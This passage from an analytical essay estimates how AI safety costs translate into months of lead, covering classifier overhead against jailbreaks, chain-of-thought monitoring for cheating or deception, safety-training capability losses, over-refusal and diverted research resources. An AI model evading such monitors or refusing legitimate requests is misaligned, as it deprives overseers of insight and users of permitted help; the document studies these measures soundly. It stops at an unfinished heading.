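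A developer could instead take the extra compute from its other work. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year and that GPT-4.5's training cost a little under $500 million. An extra 10% on that run would have cost less than $50 million, or about 1% of the research budget. OpenAI could have freed up that much compute by running slightly fewer experiments, which would have delayed its research, but probably by less than ten days. For a small overhead on the final run alone, the formula is therefore closer to an upper limit. If the overhead falls on all of a developer's compute, the developer has no spare compute to move.

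The base of the percentage matters for the same reason. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines AI systems doing alignment research for 1% of the cost of developing a new model. A 1,000% tax on that research raises its cost to only 11% of development. If the whole 11% counts as overhead, the delay at g = 30 is 11 days.

If every generation of models has the same 10% overhead, the delay stays fixed at about ten days. But the delay grows by about ten days per generation if each one needs another 10% on top of the last. Leike warns that alignment taxes could compound in this way.

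Finally, the formula assumes that an algorithmic improvement helps equally at every scale. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of neural network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at a very small scale, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute. If current improvements behave like this, a developer that trains at a smaller scale for safety also loses some of the benefit of its algorithms, and the formula understates the delay. The experiments used far less compute than a frontier model does, so the size of this effect today is unknown.

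### Overhead on serving a model

Some safety measures need extra compute only at inference, when the finished model answers requests. They make the model more expensive to run but don't delay its training, so their overhead doesn't belong in the training formula.

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that watch a conversation and block dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had a language model generate training examples from it, and trained one classifier to check users' inputs and another to check the model's outputs. Both classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In tests on questions about chemical weapons, the protected model blocked 95% of attempted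 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that the classifiers raised the cost of inference by 23.7%. They based this on the cost per token (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) for a random sample of real queries, assuming an efficient implementation. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by about 19, or 0.38 percentage points.

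A year later the overhead had almost disappeared. Attackers had been disguising harmful answers so that they looked innocent without the question, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, switched to a classifier that reads the question and answer together. This raised the classifiers' compute use by half. They then put a linear probe in front of the classifier as a filter. The probe is a simple calculation on numbers that the guarded model already produces while writing its answer. It checks all traffic and passes the suspicious 5.5% to the classifier. On a medium-sized model, such a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation than even a small separate classifier (calculated from the paper's figures).

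Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calculates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the guarded model, based on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The system needs 3.5% of the compute that the previous generation of classifiers needed. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. It was also harder to break. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions.

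These classifiers guard against misuse, so they are indirect evidence about alignment costs. They stop users from getting weapons instructions out of a model, but they don't make the model itself better aligned. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a new list of rules could adapt the method to misalignment, but their tests covered weapons. A classifier for misaligned behaviour would need good examples to learn from, and these are probably harder to get than example questions about nerve agents. The overhead figures also leave out researchers' time and testing. Still, the classifiers' overhead fell by a factor of more than 20 in a year while the protection improved, which is a good reason not to treat the first measured overhead of a safety technique as permanent.

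### From inference overhead to months of price decline

An inference overhead can be expressed as the time falling prices take to cancel it. The formula is the same, except that g is now the factor by which the price of a given capability falls each year. The result depends heavily on which price index one uses.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models with the best combination of price and performance, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. On a science test, the yearly factor ranged from 1.7 for the weakest group of models to 31 for the strongest.

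An earlier Epoch study by Cottier and colleagues found that the price per token fell much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level of performance. Newer models, especially reasoning models, use many more tokens to answer the same question, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price of an answer. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower figure, along with their later period and larger sample.

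*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much slower declines. Its index covers models of all qualities, including poor-value ones, and adjusts their list prices for capability. The adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and half of the total change came in two months when new models arrived. The adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

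| Measure of price | Annual decline | 23.7% overhead equals | 1% overhead equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per benchmark run (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5–10× | 1.1–1.6 months | 1.6–2.3 days |
| Per token (Epoch's earlier study) | 9–900× | 0.4–1.2 months | 0.5–1.7 days |
| Per token, all qualities (Zhu) | 1.7×, or about 40% | 5.0 months (95% interval 2.9–23) | 7 days (95% interval 4–33) |
| Per completed task (Zhu) | No decline established | No conversion possible | No conversion possible |

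The last two columns are calculated from the sources' rates. The last row matters most to customers, who pay for finished work rather than tokens, but it has the weakest evidence. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use per task, taken in July or August 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. Zhu also notes that the data include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's rival estimate that the cost of completing a task falls about 13-fold a year. So the price per task may be falling quickly or hardly at all. If it isn't falling, an inference overhead is a lasting extra cost that can't be converted into months.

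### Why a month of price is not a month of lead

Even where the conversion works, it does not measure how far ahead a developer is. A model whose classifiers add a 23.7% inference overhead is just as capable on its release date as it would have been without them, so a rival needs just as long to match it.

Prices also fall for everyone. If a developer's service costs 10% more to run than its rival's, waiting three weeks for prices to drop by 10% doesn't close the gap, because the rival's costs have dropped too. Leike's worry that a 10% tax could be prohibitive in a competitive market is about this lasting difference. Part of the fall in prices also comes from competition squeezing profit margins rather than from technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

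Moreover, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. At those rates, it rises 23.7% every one to two months (calculated). Customers who accept such increases for better performance might not notice a safety overhead of 1%.

Inference overhead can still reduce a lead if it takes chips away from training. Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 40% of its compute to serve customers and 60% for training and research, and cannot get more chips. An inference overhead of 23.7% would take up another 9.5% of its total compute, leaving 50.5% for training and research. That is equivalent to a training overhead of 19%, or a delay of about 18 days at g = 30. An inference overhead of 1% would cause a delay of less than a day. If the developer raises its prices or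 rents more chips instead, its training may not be delayed. However, overhead on AI agents that do the developer's own research slows that research directly.

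## How does lost capability turn into months?

Suppose safety training makes a model slightly worse at mathematics or programming, so its score drops. A developer can convert that drop into time in two ways. It can find out how much extra compute would restore the score and then apply the compute formula. Or it can divide the lost points by the number of points that leading models gain in a year.

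### Buying the performance back

Leike takes the first route in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If an aligned model needs T% more compute at inference to match the unaligned model's performance, it has a T% alignment tax. One way to use the extra compute is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best one. If every request needs best-of-2, the model uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100%.

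Leike's second example overstates the tax. In it, 10% of tasks need best-of-4, and he puts the tax at 4 × 10% = 40%. But the model would have written one of those four answers anyway, so only three are extra and the tax is 30%.

Like classifier overhead, this tax delays training only if it takes chips away from training. For the hypothetical developer that uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, a 30% tax on everything it serves would use another 12% of its compute and leave 48% for training and research. That is equivalent to a 25% training overhead, which is a delay of 0.8 months if effective compute grows thirtyfold a year (g = 30). At Leike's figure of 40%, the tax would have caused a delay of 1.1 months, and best-of-2 on every request would cause a delay of 3.9 months.

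Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, developed a version of this measure for training compute. They wanted to compare improvements that developers add after a model's main training, such as web access or better prompts. They express each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to calculate:

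1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the improvement and measure the performance again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If it would take five times the training compute to match the improvement, the gain is 5.

The same steps work for a loss, which gives a gain below 1. Suppose an aligned model does only as well as an unaligned model trained with half the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 0.5, so the developer needs twice the compute to make up the loss, a delay of 2.4 months at g = 30. This assumes that the larger model's gain would also be 0.5. Davidson and colleagues warn that an improvement's effect can change with model size, and the same may be true of a loss.

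The growth rate should include every kind of progress that could make up the loss. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute for pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, and that improvements after pretraining raise the total to more than thirtyfold. If the lost capability can be restored only through pretraining, doubling effective compute takes 3.6 months instead of 2.4.

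A compute-equivalent gain is specific to a benchmark and can be very different on another. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's training improved instruction following as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. At g = 30, InstructGPT would be 29 months ahead on instruction following and have no lead on those other benchmarks. The estimates are also rough, because Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and could often calculate only a minimum. They based their estimate of a gain of about 400 for an AI agent answering questions on a trend line through two points.

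The survey also suggests that a developer may be able to avoid the wait by spending more on inference. On one mathematics benchmark, having a second model choose the best of 100 answers improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold, but made each answer about 200 times as expensive. That might be acceptable for a few important research problems but not for millions of customers. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise the best answer.

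### Dividing the loss by the trend

The second route needs a score that rises at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. In another analysis, it found a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024. At these rates, one ECI point corresponds to 24 to 26 days.

Time horizons need one more step. METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, publishes the length of task that each model completes half the time. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of these horizons because it rises in roughly a straight line. Losing a given percentage of the horizon therefore costs the same number of months whether the horizon was one hour or ten:

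months lost = doubling time × log₂(old horizon / new horizon)

If horizons double every four months, a drop from ten hours to eight costs 4 × log₂(1.25), or 1.3 months.

| Loss | Trend | Months (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ECI point | 14–15 points a year | 0.8–0.9 |
| 2 ECI points | 14–15 points a year | 1.6–1.7 |
| 5 ECI points | 14–15 points a year | 4.0–4.3 |
| 10% shorter time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | 0.6 |
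| 20% shorter time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | 1.3 |
| 50% shorter time horizon | Doubling every 4 months | 4.0 |

The choice of trend matters a good deal. Models without reasoning training have gained only 6 ECI points a year, according to Epoch. If a developer gave up reasoning training for safety and its models then improved at that rate, it would take four months to make up two points. It would also keep falling further behind its rivals, so the loss would be an ongoing slowdown rather than a one-time delay.

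Noise also makes small losses hard to measure. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71 in Epoch's table, with a 90% interval from 158.95 to 164.88. That is about two and a half months of progress in either direction, so a two-point difference between two companies' models may not be real. A developer comparing two versions of its own model on the same tests can probably detect smaller losses, because much of the error affects both versions alike.

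### Testing the trend on an 8-point gap

Epoch AI estimated the gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 at 8 points, or 4 months. This estimate is a good test of the second route because it is in both units. At 14–15 points a year, 8 points should take 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch AI also describes the gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart. The same 8 points therefore correspond to between 4 and 8.5 months, depending on the method.

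The four-month figure is low partly because Epoch uses a generous rule for when a follower has caught up. The stricter rule gives six months, which is close to the trend. Epoch also counts from when the matched model loses the lead rather than from its release, so if that model led for seven weeks, the measured lag is seven weeks shorter.

The frontier also moved unusually fast in the months that matter for this average. The highest score rose 8.7 points in 5.1 months, from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 (calculated from Epoch's scores). After such a fast rise, a follower 8 points behind is fewer months behind than the long-run trend implies.

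The comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 errs in the other direction because it includes a period of slow progress. The highest score rose by only 0.3 points in the three months after GPT-5's release in August 2025. GPT-5.5 also wasn't the first model at its level, since GPT-5.4 Pro had come within 0.2 points of it seven weeks earlier. The frontier took 6.9 months to rise from GPT-5's score to GPT-5.4 Pro's, which roughly agrees with the trend.

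Epoch's recalculations of the index add to the uncertainty. Kimi K2.6 is 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro in the table published with the 8-point estimate, and 10.7 points behind in the later table that gives the 14-point trend. At 14 points a year, those gaps equal 6.6 and 9.2 months. A developer should take the loss and the trend from the same edition of the index.

For losses of only a point or two, the delay can depend more on release dates than on the trend. Suppose a safety measure had lowered every OpenAI model's score by two points, which equals 1.7 months on the trend. OpenAI reached 150 points with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. With the loss, it would not have reached 150 until GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, a delay of 4.1 months. OpenAI reached 156.2 points with GPT-5.3 Codex on February 5, 2026. With the loss, it would have passed that level 28 days later with GPT-5.4 Pro (calculated from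 Epoch's later table).

The trend still gives the best single estimate when nobody knows which period the loss will fall in, but a result of six and a half months is better read as a range of four to nine months.

### What alignment training has cost so far

When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. Leike reports that OpenAI removed most of the loss, but not all of it, by mixing ordinary pretraining data into the later training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar result from a later study, in which RLHF, the method behind InstructGPT, weakened translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Merging models by combining their weights was the best remedy, but a small loss remained.

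*Safety Tax* has the clearest figures for reasoning models. The researchers trained s1.1-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain has long reasoning before the response. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500), and counted how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 other questions.

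| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had raised the average by 22.6 points. SafeChain removed 7.1 of those points, almost a third, and halved the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so a measure that causes hardly any delay can still greatly reduce capability.

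The loss also depends on how well the examples suit the model. SafeChain's examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, and training a related 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on them lowered its GPQA score by only one point. The safety gain was also small, with harmful answers falling from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. A capability loss can therefore come without a safety gain, and sometimes it results from poor training.

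These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose, because the researchers did all the reasoning training first and then trained only on safety examples. In R1's final training stage, DeepSeek tried to improve safety and reasoning together, much as OpenAI had mixed pretraining data into InstructGPT's training.

Newer methods are designed to reduce the loss in other ways. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several, including one that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning can give a better balance. Brevity alone can't explain this, because DirectRefusal had the shortest reasoning and the largest loss. *SAVeR²* picks training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results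 that a program can check.

None of these results shows how much capability a 2026 frontier model loses from its safety training. The losses reported in *Safety Tax* range from one point to more than 30 on models of the same size, so they are a poor basis for guessing a frontier model's loss.

### The price of readable reasoning

Developers may also give up some capability so they can see what a model is doing. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of cheating or deception. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports how well this works and what developers give up to use it.

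*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind that report, measures monitorability by multiplying the share of cases with a given behaviour that the monitor catches by the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly passes. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers.

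To find the cost, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that did equally well on mathematics, science and coding tests. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. Spending that extra compute on longer reasoning by the large model would have made it slightly more capable but much harder to monitor than the small one. OpenAI calls this cost a monitorability tax.

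The tax could be small when measured in months of lead. If the small model needs twice the inference compute, and the same hypothetical developer uses it for only the riskiest 10% of its traffic, the delay at g = 30 would be about a week. The small model also needs less pretraining compute, which would offset some of the extra inference compute. But longer reasoning takes more time, which OpenAI did not count. For AI agents that do the developer's own research, slower answers could matter more than the cost of the chips.

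The results have other limits. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the pattern. The capability tests covered the same fields as the training, so the small model might do worse on unfamiliar work.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how easy it is to monitor, and the direction of that link varied by model and subject. One model with 1.5 billion parameters became highly monitorable after training on instruction-following tasks, but its performance fell substantially.

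The tax could rise if future training makes reasoning harder to read. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had not clearly reduced monitorability in the two large OpenAI training runs they examined, but they warn that larger runs or new model designs might. A developer would then have to give up an efficient training method to keep its models' reasoning readable, which could delay it by months, compared with days for a longer chain of thought. OpenAI has since published monitorability results for models up to GPT-5.4 and released part of its test suite, so other developers can watch for a decline.

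### Why a single benchmark won't do

Converting a 10-point benchmark drop into months requires knowing what 10 points mean on that test. SafeChain lowered s1.1-32B's score by 10 points on AIME24 and 4.2 points on MATH500. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the model solved three fewer. On MATH500, it solved 21 fewer out of 500, which raised its error rate by half, from 8.4% to 12.6% (calculated).

The second route fails completely on saturated tests, where the leading models already score close to 100%. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 60% to 90% in one year and from 97% to 98% in a later one. A two-point loss would be worth 0.8 months at the first rate and 24 months at the second. The 24-month figure isn't evidence of a two-year lag, because the test has almost no questions left that could show progress and a few badly marked answers might account for the whole loss.

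The compute route fails there for a similar reason. If a model trained with ten times the compute scores no higher, nobody can tell how much compute would make up a loss. An index of many benchmarks avoids part of the problem, because its harder tests still separate the leading models after the easier ones no longer do. It also averages over uneven losses like InstructGPT's. But a developer has to run the whole set on both versions of its model, and a safety method that damages one important skill may barely change the average.

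### Refusing is different from being unable

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Leike counts this as a performance tax because customers get no benefit from the model's abilities when it refuses their legitimate requests. But the model may still have those abilities, and in that case neither way of converting lost capability into months works well.

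Extra compute doesn't help much if a model refuses every time, because best-of-4 will produce four refusals. Davidson and colleagues faced the reverse problem with AI agents that did things a plain language model could not. They gave no compute-equivalent gain for these cases because no realistic amount of training compute would have produced the same result. The trend route does give a number, but it is misleading because benchmarks count refusals as wrong answers. The model appears to be months behind in ability when the developer may only need to adjust a filter or retrain it on better examples.

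The effect on a lead therefore depends on who is using the model. Over-refusal can drive away a company's customers, but the company's researchers may be able to use a version without the restriction, in which case its internal lead doesn't shrink. Lost reasoning ability affects both customers and researchers.

Lost ability and refusal can be hard to tell apart in published scores. DirectRefusal training taught s1.1-32B to think briefly and then refuse, so some of the model's 31-point loss may come from refused problems or from reasoning that stopped too early. SafeChain is a clearer case of lost ability. When asked for a Spanish swear word beginning with F, the original model worked out the right answer. After SafeChain training, the model didn't refuse, but it could no longer find the word.

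## How do research delay and diverted resources turn into months?

A month's delay on the critical path makes the finished model a month late. Safety work that runs alongside a longer step doesn't delay the model, provided the people and chips involved couldn't have shortened that step. Neither case requires a rate for converting resources into months, but both require knowing which steps determine the finishing date, and outsiders rarely do.

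Leike's nine months for GPT-3 are a good example. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he describes steps that had to happen in sequence. Staff collected prompts and example answers, trained the model on them, and then collected people's comparisons of its answers. They trained a second model to predict those comparisons, used that model for reinforcement learning, and had people evaluate the result. Each step typically needed some debugging and repetition, so a bigger team could have shortened only parts of the process.

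Leike doesn't say how much this delayed OpenAI's next model, and it may have been very little. The work didn't hold up sales of GPT-3, since OpenAI was already selling access to the untuned version. It began after pretraining, when the pretraining chips were free for other uses. The next model needed chips, data and better algorithms, and other teams at OpenAI could work on all of these while one team aligned GPT-3.

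Alignment work delays the next model only if that model depends on it and the work takes longer than the other preparations. Suppose a developer wants its newly aligned model to write training data for the next one, and the other preparations for the next training run take six months. Nine months of alignment work would delay the run by three months, and three months would not delay it. Cutting the work from nine months to three, as OpenAI did, would let the developer release the current model six months earlier, but the next model only three months earlier.

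Extra resources can't always make up for a delay on the critical path. A training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If a developer finds a safety problem late and has to restart the run, it loses all the time the run has taken so far. More compute lets a developer run more experiments at once, but each experiment still contains calculations that must wait for earlier ones, as *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains. Starting the safety work sooner is often better than adding resources. For example, Leike expected that people would need AI help to judge a model's answers on very hard tasks. A developer that builds the tools for this before it has a model that can do such tasks keeps the work off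 the critical path.

### Diverting a share of staff and chips

Safety work done in parallel still uses people and chips that could have sped up other research. To estimate the delay, suppose that research speed varies as resources to the power α. If a developer diverts a share s of its resources, research that would have taken H months now takes:

new duration = H × (1 − s)^(−α)

At α = 1, losing a fifth of the resources makes research a fifth slower. At lower values of α the slowdown is smaller, because the developer drops its least useful projects first or because some researchers were duplicating each other's work. The table shows the delay, calculated from the formula, to research that would otherwise have taken 12 months.

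| Share diverted | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 months | 0.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 10% | 0.4 months | 0.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 20% | 0.8 months | 1.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 50% | 2.8 months | 5.0 months | 12.0 months |

These are the delays at the end of the research. A developer that diverts 20% of its resources at α = 1 is 2.4 months behind after 12 calendar months and three months behind when it finishes in month 15.

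The formula also assumes that research stays slow for as long as the diversion lasts, which may be too pessimistic. In the standard economic model that Chan and colleagues use, ideas get harder to find as software improves. A developer that has made less progress therefore has easier improvements left to find, so it recovers some of its speed. Its resources also keep growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that staff and experimental compute each roughly triple every year.

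At that growth rate and α = 1, permanently diverting 20% of resources delays the developer by 1.6 months after one year and 2.1 months after two. The simple formula gives 4.8 months after two years. The delay never exceeds 2.4 months, the time resources take to grow by 25% and replace what the developer diverted (calculated from Chan and colleagues' equation). If this model is right, a permanent diversion slows progress at first but eventually amounts to a one-time shift. For a diversion of a year or less, the two methods differ by less than a month.

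### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. One of his sources said it could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

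The words "to date" matter even more, because they keep the amount fixed while the company grows. If OpenAI's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips overall, 20% of its July 2023 compute would have been 6% of the total a year later and less than 2% after two years. The table shows how much research time OpenAI would have lost over the four years under each reading, calculated with the simple formula at α = 0.5.

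| Reading of the pledge | Research time lost by July 2027 |
|---|---|
| 20% of all OpenAI's compute, however much it grows | 5.1 months |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 1.0 month |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | About a week |

The actual figure was probably lower than the second one, since half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions but later said it was still upholding the commitment, though the 2023 announcement had tied the compute to the Superalignment effort. An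 estimate that converts a pledge like this into months should use the compute that safety researchers actually received.

### What the exponent might be

The right α depends partly on what the developer diverts. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1% cut in one input reduces its research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. For example, if compute makes up two-thirds of spending, a 1% cut in compute reduces research effort by about 0.67%.

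Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59–75% of research spending at a leading AI company, with a central value of 67%. That leaves about a third for staff. With those shares, diverting 20% of the staff from a 12-month research project would delay it by 0.9 months, diverting 20% of the compute by 1.9 months, and diverting 20% of both by 3.0 months (calculated). Moving 100 people out of a hypothetical research staff of 2,000 would delay the same project by about six days.

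These figures assume that halving research effort halves research speed. Trammell gives a reason to expect a smaller loss. If a company doubles its researchers, the new ones might duplicate the old ones' work, and making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, therefore assume an exponent of at most 1 on research effort.

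The available estimates are higher. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models and get an exponent of 1.40. With that exponent, diverting 20% of all resources would cause a delay of 4.4 months, but doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers, which they note misses ideas borrowed from other fields. An exponent of 1 or a little less seems a better assumption for a cut to all resources.

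Published "returns to research" usually describe how much better software eventually gets when research effort doubles, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The formula uses a different quantity, so these figures don't belong in it. Cunningham and colleagues put these returns at about 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, with wide uncertainty.

### Can researchers replace compute?

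A company that diverts chips might compensate by designing its experiments more carefully, and one that diverts staff might compensate by running more experiments. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, chips and staff are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Above 1, they replace each other fairly easily.

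Whitfill and Wu estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used more compute per employee. If they did so because compute could do some of the researchers' work, the elasticity is 2.58. But larger models may also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

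The data are not enough to tell which version is right. They contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89, so even the finding that compute easily replaces researchers is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

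For a modest diversion, the disagreement over elasticity changes the answer substantially only if the elasticity is near zero. At an elasticity of 2.58, diverting 20% of staff still sets the company back 0.9 months, and diverting 20% of compute still sets it back 1.9. Near zero, research moves at the speed of the scarcer input. If staff and compute are exactly in balance, losing 20% of either sets the company back three months. If the company already has more chips than its researchers can use, it can divert some chips without any delay. All these results are calculated.

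The elasticity matters much more when one input grows very large. In an example from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, which uses an elasticity of about 0.8, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With the same elasticity, a developer that diverted 20% of its human staff would still lose about 0.9 months.

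A developer can get better evidence from its own managers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Asking how much progress they would lose with a fifth less of each would be more useful for estimating the delay from diverted resources. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, which would be more reliable but more expensive.

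### Effective serial speed as a common unit

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research measures slowdowns like these as lost effective serial speed. At 80% speed, 12 months of progress takes 15 months (12/0.8). The diverted-share formula gives the same result with s = 20% and α = 1.

A 20% slowdown affects all of a developer's staff and chips. Diverting 20% of them may delay the developer less, because the rest still work at full speed. At α = 0.5, diverting 36% of its resources would slow the developer by 20% (calculated).

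Converting different alignment costs into months lets us add them together. Suppose a hypothetical developer diverts 10% of its staff and 5% of its compute. With exponents of 0.33 for staff and 0.67 for compute, each diversion reduces research speed to about 97% of normal, and together they reduce it to 93%. Research that would have taken 12 months then takes 12.9. If the developer also stops all research for half a month, the total is 13.4 months.

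Using one speed for the whole company can still obscure which stages determine the finishing date (the critical path). If researchers work 20% more slowly while they wait for a 90-day training run, the run finishes on the same day. Their slower work delays the next model only if the next training run has to wait for it. A developer can get a better estimate by calculating the slowdown for each stage and counting only the stages on the critical path.

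### Overhead on AI research agents

AI agents now do part of the research at leading companies, so a safety measure that increases the compute they need reduces the company's research labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats AI research labour as the company's physical compute multiplied by how efficiently it runs its models. If a safety measure adds 25% to the compute each agent needs, the same chips can run only 80% as many agents (1/1.25), so AI labour falls by 20%.

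The exponent is then the share of research spending that goes on running these agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share. If the share were 10%, the 25% overhead would delay 12 months of research by about eight days. At 50%, the delay would be 1.4 months. An overhead of 1%, like that of Anthropic's newest classifiers, would delay the research by less than two days even if the share were 50% (calculated).

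Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development work done by AI with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The estimate measures work rather than spending, but if AI's share of spending were also 26%, a 25% overhead would delay research by 0.7 months per 12 months. As companies hand more research to agents, the same percentage overhead will cause a longer delay.

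Making the agents less capable has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite older research on how well extra inference compute can make up for a weaker model, which implies that losing one ECI point is like running 14–26% fewer agents (calculated). They warn that this research is out of date and combines two studies with different tasks and models. If it is roughly right, even a small drop in capability could slow a company's research more than a 1% classifier overhead does.

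A safety measure may also slow each agent, for instance by making it wait for approval. The company can run more agents to do the same total work, but that doesn't shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the last. If every step takes 25% longer, a 12-month project whose critical path is such a chain takes 15 months. When agents work independently on many small tasks, the same wait might cause almost no overall delay.

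## What did the safety pauses of 2026 cost in lead?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work for safety reasons several times in 2026, and usually said roughly how long each pause lasted. The resulting delay to their next models is much harder to find, because it depends on whether the paused work was on the critical path.

### OpenAI's summer pause

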